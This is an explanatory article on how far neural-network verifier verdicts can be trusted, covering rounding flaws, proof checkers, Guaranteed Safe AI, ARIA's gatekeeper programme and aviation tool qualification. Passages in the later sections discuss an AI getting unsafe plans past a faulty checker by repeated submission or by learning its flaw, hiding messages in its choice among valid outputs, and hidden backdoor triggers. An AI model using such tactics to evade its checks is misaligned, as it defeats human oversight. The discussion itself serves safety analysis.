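To exploit the first flaw, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The old certifier then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

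The old method was also unsound in theory. To bound the Lipschitz constant, a certifier needs each layer's norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm. Replacing the matrix M with MᵀM squares the norm, so the method can repeat the calculation on the new matrix and take an extra square root. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the norm is 2, and the two methods give:

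| Repetitions | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certifier more cautious, while stopping power iteration early can produce a false proof.

A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the product of the hidden layers' norms limits how far a change in the input can move the last hidden layer. For each pair of labels, the certifier multiplies this product by the length of the difference between the labels' rows in the final weight matrix, which gives a Lipschitz constant for the gap between their scores.

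Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against conditions the programmer states. They proved that if the program certifies an output, then for any input that produces it, no change within the radius can alter the label. The proof is about real numbers, which the compiled program represents as exact fractions. Most square roots aren't fractions, so the program computes guaranteed upper limits for them. To keep the numbers from getting longer, it also cuts them to 16 decimal places in each repetition and adds the resulting error to the bound.

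The verified program certified 95.74% of test digits at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the unverified certifier, which certified 95.76% on the same network. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds. Computing the Lipschitz constants, which happens once per network, took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which do poorly on harder tasks; the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 57.7% of images correctly.

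### When the network rounds

Murray, one of this certifier's three developers, later refuted it with counterexamples. On ordinary networks the counterexamples appeared only at tiny radii, but on networks with a large added constant they appeared at standard radii. They come from running the network in single precision, whereas the Dafny proof describes the network as a function on real numbers, so the proof was not at fault.

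A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Two almost identical inputs can round differently, so the outputs may differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L for the real-valued network and subtracts two allowances for rounding. The corrected condition, for each competing label, is

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m is the winning label's lead as the running network computed it, and ε is the radius. E₁ covers rounding at the certified input, L·ε covers the move to any other input within the radius, and E₂ covers rounding at that other input. If m is 2 and L·ε is 1.7, the old check passes with 0.3 to spare. The new check also passes if E₁ and E₂ are each 0.1, but fails if they are each 0.2.

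The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most slightly more than its norm, then adds new rounding error proportional to the size of its values. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold. In the altered networks, the added constant makes the values and the allowances so large that the new certifier certifies nothing at the standard radii. It also rejected every counterexample Murray had found on the ordinary networks.

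The comparison with GPUPoly showed that most networks keep nearly all their certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified), but the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half. It loses more because CIFAR-10 has larger inputs and a smaller standard radius, which make the rounding allowance large relative to L·ε. Network size does not explain the difference, since a character classifier with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point.

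An engineer can recover some of the lost certified accuracy before deployment by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the single-precision values differ. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 16.96% to 25.57%. Also using the double-precision run to measure the size of each layer's values, instead of relying on worst-case limits, raised it to 27.52%. On a particle-physics task, the allowances had reduced certified accuracy from 62.69% to 59.13%, and the two measurements together raised it to 61.97%.

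Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, but the new certifier is a separate, unproved Python program of about 2,000 lines. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the Dafny program's results on three image networks, which is good evidence for that part only. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both the Rocq proof and the Python code. Rocq checks every step of the proof, so a human auditor can focus on the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, but the Python code has no comparable check.

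The theorem also assumes that the machine handles very small numbers in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them with zero in single precision, and therefore ran the networks with other software. An extension of the theory covers TensorFlow's behaviour, but only on paper.

### Proving the bounding rules

Tobler and colleagues note that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Verifying large tools that developers keep changing, such as α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, would be a huge task. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* presents ProveSound, which instead checks the mathematical rules such tools use for bound propagation. Developers write these rules in the language ConstraintFlow.

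A rule computes limits for one neuron from the limits on its inputs. ProveSound uses unknowns for the inputs, their limits and the weights. It assumes that the limits on the inputs are right, applies the rule, and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether the neuron's value can fall outside the new limits. Take the earlier bug in which the code always multiplied a weight w by the upper limit u, even when w was negative. The question for Z3 is whether these conditions can all hold:

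- l ≤ x ≤ u
- y = w·x
- y > w·u

They can, for instance when w = −1, l = −1, u = 1 and x = −1. Then y is 1, which exceeds the rule's upper bound of −1. For the correct rule, the answer is "unsat".

If every rule turns valid limits into valid limits, any sequence of rules does too, so the result holds for networks of any depth. The result still depends on the number of inputs per neuron, which the user has to cap. With a cap of 2,048, proving DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums took about 15 minutes. For pooling layers, the cap was ten.

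Some rules trace a bound back through the network until they reach the input layer, which may take any number of steps. For these rules, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that should hold at every step. ProveSound proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

Proving a verifier correct is most useful when developers modify a published method. One implementation of DeepPoly saves time by reusing bounds from earlier layers, a change the original pen-and-paper proof doesn't cover. ProveSound proved a version of this variant sound, along with new rules for activation functions that existing tools did not support.

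ProveSound would catch a wrong sign or slope in a rule, but it would have missed several of the bugs described earlier. In the average-pooling bug, the formula for an average was right, but auto_LiRPA applied it to the wrong windows. ProveSound takes the list of inputs in each window as given, so its proof would have succeeded. It also doesn't cover the code that combines the nine conditions for a digit classifier or tracks subproblems in branch and bound. Its proofs ignore rounding and leave out Sigmoid and Tanh, for which soundness may be undecidable.

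The rules also have to be turned into fast code. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that applying them one neuron at a time would be far too slow, and translates them into operations on whole layers. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds Scepter, a program that generates code for a specific network architecture. With such tools, developers no longer copy the rules into a verifier by hand, but a bug in the translation could still make a sound rule produce wrong bounds.

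### What remains to trust

Most of these proofs rest on axioms, statements their developers assume without proof. Tobler and colleagues assume the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms behind Gram iteration. Murray lists ten axioms about matrix norms, and Rocq can print the ones each theorem uses. These axioms are standard mathematics, but a mistake in one would undermine every result that depends on it. Suppose someone assumed that a matrix's norm is never larger than its largest entry. This is false, because a two-by-two matrix of ones has a norm of 2, but a certifier that relied on it could pass every check in the proof assistant and still issue false proofs.

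The proofs also don't cover the compiler or the hardware. Kohlen and colleagues' theorem covers their program only down to its LLVM code, which an ordinary compiler then turns into machine code. The program uses AVX-512 instructions, which avoid the rounding-mode switches that had led Hartmanns to inspect compiled code by hand. The guarantee still depends on the compiler translating each instruction correctly and the processor rounding as the formal model assumes.

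Finally, the proof assistant is also a program and can have bugs. Isabelle limits this risk with a small kernel that implements the rules of logic and checks every theorem. A bug in the much larger proof-search code can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty proof. A bug in the kernel could, and it might affect any theorem that used the faulty rule. Running the finished proof through an independently written checker reduces this risk.

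Dafny and ProveSound don't have such a kernel. Dafny translates the program and its stated conditions into formulas and normally sends them to Z3, the solver that ProveSound also uses. ProveSound's queries involve non-linear real arithmetic, one of the weak areas that the OpFuzz campaign exposed. A false "unsat" from Z3 could therefore make an unsound bounding rule or a faulty certifier look proved.

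## What a verdict is worth in an argument that an AI system is safe

Even a verifier with a machine-checked proof only determines whether a specified property holds. Anyone arguing that an AI system is safe must also show that this was the right property to verify and that the result holds under the conditions in which the system will operate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to rest AI safety on three components:

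- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the rest of the car, the other road users and the weather. A backup system would follow a smaller set of core rules whenever the car left the conditions the model describes.

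"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound limit on the probability of failure is level 9. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. A correct "unsat" would belong at level 9, but the verdict looks exactly the same when the proof behind it is false.

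In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues say little about errors in the verifier itself. They explain in a footnote that people need not understand the AI system or the proof, because they can trust a checker with "a few hundred lines of human-written code". They give no probability that the verifier or its checker is wrong.

They do give one for the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

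(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, (1 − ε)^n is only 37%. If the verifier's proof is false with probability d, independently of the model's errors, the result becomes (1 − d)(1 − ε)^n.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an output through only if it comes with a proof.

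The programme has since dropped its machine-learning work because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills. It also cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million meant for machine learning now goes to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs, with first applications in cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

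The new focus has good precedent. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But seL4 is conventional software, so its success doesn't show that learned systems can have similar guarantees.

Ammann's thesis is more explicit about the checker than the 2024 paper is. It describes a database in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". It also calls for a checker that works in parallel and rechecks only what has changed. Those features would make checking faster, but they would also add code that could contain soundness bugs.

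A checker needs to be more reliable as a gatekeeper for an AI system than as an engineer's tool, because the AI can keep submitting plans. Suppose a faulty checker accepts 3% of unsafe plans, independently each time. If the AI submits 100 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. An AI trained on the checker's verdicts could get unsafe plans accepted more often by learning what the fault is. ARIA expects a trusted checker to be much harder to trick than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case, but this is true only if the checker is sound.

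### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof describes a model that may not match the world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) responds mainly to two of them, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. One dispute is over DNA synthesis machines. Dickson argues that we shouldn't expect them to come with proofs of safety, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of a whole human body.

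Ammann replies that a guarantee can be cautious instead of exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model their interaction in a tiny patch of membrane. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is the safer kind of error. However, the argument relies on a complete list of surface proteins and a cautious model of how they bind. It also covers only infection, not DNA sequences that code for toxins.

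Steve Omohundro, who worked on the 2024 paper, suggests a simpler approach in a comment on the reply, which is to have the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof is then easy, because the machine only has to look up the sequence, but the board has to get the biology right.

This illustrates an objection in Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal shifts the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate and the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

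Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. He adds that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. The claim about rounding is too strong for ordinary networks in single precision, where Murray found false proofs only at tiny radii. The claim about size is harder to dismiss, and Omohundro accepts that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers. The gatekeeper is meant to avoid the size problem by checking each output instead of the network.

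An AI could still hide a message in an output that passes the check, such as by choosing among several correct solutions. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If the checker accepted a false proof of uniqueness, the AI could again hide a message in its choice of solution.

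Dickson also says that supporters expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe calls this unfair, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This objection is right about the proposal, but a guarantee stated as a probability has to include the chance that the proof is false.

Both sides favour monitoring the system while it runs, but Hatfield-Dodds remarks that this would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Ammann sees monitoring as a defence against errors in the world model. It can also defend against errors in the verifier if the monitor and verifier don't share code or assumptions. In one design, a simple backup controller can take over from an advanced one. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next two steps, which is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe indefinitely.

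### How much doubt a proof leaves

Made-up figures can illustrate how much a proof should change an engineer's mind. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidate systems have the required property. The tool proves it for 80% of those, or 560, and gives false proofs for 3% of the other 300, or 9. So 9 of the 569 proofs are false, and a reported proof lowers the chance that a system lacks the property from 30% to 1.6%.

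The engineer might accept only systems that a second tool, with the same rates, also proves.

| Check | Correct proofs | False proofs | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 560 | 9 | 1.6% |
| Second tool, independent errors | 448 | 0.27 | 0.06% |
| Second tool repeats one in ten of the false proofs | 448 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Second tool gives identical answers | 560 | 9 | 1.6% |

The value of a second tool's agreement depends almost entirely on whether the tools' errors are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning for redundant sensors: if each fails with a probability of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². But even a small overlap in the tools' errors more than triples the doubt that remains when they agree. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT once agreed on ten false proofs because they shared a library, so the second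 verdict added no evidence for those networks.

The share of proofs that are wrong also depends on how many of the submitted systems have the property. If only 100 of the 1,000 do, the same tool gives 80 correct proofs and 27 false ones, so about a quarter of its proofs are wrong. The share rises because more of the systems lack the property, even though the tool is no less reliable on each kind of system.

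Nobody knows the 3%, because it can't be worked out from competition results or bug counts. The best direct evidence comes from SoundnessBench, where some tools gave no false proofs on the 206 planted counterexamples. These aren't a random sample of the flawed systems a tool will be used on, but even if they were, a clean result would only show with 95% confidence that the false-proof rate is below about 1.4%. At that rate, a proof would still leave a doubt of about 0.8%.

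### Why one in a million needs more than a proof

Suppose a regulator accepts at most one failure in a million missions. The verifier reports that failure is impossible, but there is a 1.6% chance that this verdict is wrong. If the system fails once in 1,000 missions when the verdict is wrong, the engineer should expect about 16 failures per million missions, which is 16 times the limit.

A better tool could in theory close this gap on its own. To reduce the doubt to one in a million, it would have to give false proofs for no more than about one in 540,000 flawed systems. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the tool on about 1.6 million instances with known counterexamples and getting no false proofs.

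Ordinary testing takes less effort to make up the difference. Suppose that systems with the property never fail, and that the others fail at some unknown rate. The engineer runs N realistic missions without a failure. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in those missions, and a very low rate does little harm, so the worst case is a rate of roughly one in N. In that case, the engineer needs about 5,900 clean missions to get from the 1.6% doubt to a failure probability of one in a million. Without the proof, starting from a doubt of 30%, the engineer would need about 137,000. With these figures, the proof replaces about 131,000 missions.

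This works only if the test missions resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can hide a cryptographically hard-to-find trigger in a model, and that attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. Clean tests then provide little reassurance, so the engineer depends much more on the proof, and therefore on the verifier.

### What regulated industries ask of a tool

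Civil aviation aims for failure rates much lower than one in a million: an airliner should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators require stricter software development and checking when an error would have worse consequences, but they don't expect suppliers to demonstrate that a program meets this rate.

Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a supplier has to qualify a tool, such as a verifier, if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The companion standard DO-330 defines five levels of qualification. A tool that writes flight code can introduce an error and may need level 1, the strictest. A verifier can only miss an error, so it usually needs level 5, which requires the supplier to state what the tool must do in its intended use and show that it does so. If the supplier also uses the verifier's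 verdict to skip other kinds of checks on the most critical software, the verifier needs level 4, which also requires evidence about how it was developed.

These rules give suppliers a reason to use proof certificates. If a qualified checker examines every proof, the large and frequently changing verifier shouldn't need qualification for that purpose.

DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, also requires the supplier to justify the soundness of the method and any assumptions about the target computer. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. Suppliers using current neural network tools would struggle to meet these requirements, because the ONNX format has no formal meaning and most verifiers ignore how the deployed network rounds.

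The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant must assess how conversion changes the model's behaviour, and verify the stability and robustness of both versions. Formal methods are one possible way to provide the evidence. A proof about the ONNX file alone would therefore not meet all of these requirements.

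ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Its second part, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, including which properties to check and over which range of inputs. It is mainly a guide to assessment and does not replace tool qualification.

None of these documents gives the false-proof rate needed for the calculation. Qualification can also miss bugs that the supplier's tests do not trigger, like the one in auto_LiRPA's average pooling.

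### Small properties and large ones

The properties that tools prove today are small. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance take five measurements and choose one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for these networks. The one about "clear of conflict" is just a range for each of the five inputs and a comparison of the output scores.

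In Komendantskaya's example of one car following another, the network has only two inputs, the distance p and the relative speed v. If B is the braking strength, the network must brake at least that hard whenever p > v²/(2B). This condition and the laws of motion are enough to prove that the cars never collide, as long as the car in front keeps a constant speed.

Image networks have many more inputs, but the usual property covers only tiny changes to one known picture. Ideally, it would cover every picture the network might receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no mathematical definition, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training pictures. Proving the property for 100 pictures doesn't establish it for the next one the camera takes.

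An argument that a general-purpose AI system is safe would need much broader properties, such as "the system never gives harmful advice". Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that the system never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. They also sketch a definition of harm, roughly that an action harms someone if it leads to a result worse than a default and another action would have led to a better result. To use this definition, engineers would need a value for every outcome, an agreed default and a model of what would have happened otherwise.

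The input space is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces. A verifier can handle an enormous set of inputs if it has a simple shape, such as a range of values for each pixel, but nobody knows a simple shape that contains exactly the prompts that matter.

Ammann accepts this limit and does not think the approach is promising for chatbots. It is better suited to tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood and engineers can state what must not happen.

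### A wrong verdict or a wrong specification

A false proof and a badly chosen property can lead to the same accident, but they need different remedies. A second tool or a certificate can expose a false proof, but not a badly chosen property.

No study has measured whether faulty specifications or false proofs are more common in real projects, but NeuroCodeBench allows a rough comparison. Tool developers found at least four faulty specifications among its several hundred programs, so the error rate was probably around 1% or less. About 4% of the eight software verifiers' proofs were false, and one tool produced all the false ones. On this evidence, a specification error is a smaller risk than a bad verifier, but probably a bigger risk than a good one.

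These slips are easy to find because the programs did not match what their designers meant. A specification can also match its designers' intent exactly but omit something important. The language model in Frozen Lake satisfied its safety property by never falling into the water, but it could never reach the goal. Such omissions are more likely when the property is broad, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that optimisation makes them worse. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it.

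For general-purpose AI, the specification is therefore probably the larger risk. Ammann likewise expects trust to rest increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof tools improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification misses something important, and the verifier leaves 1.6% doubt. The total doubt is then about 11.4%. Adding an independent second verifier reduces it to about 10.1%, while halving the chance of a bad specification instead reduces it to about 6.5%. For a property as simple as the one for the two cars, where an expert can check the formula in a few minutes, adding the second verifier may well be more worthwhile.
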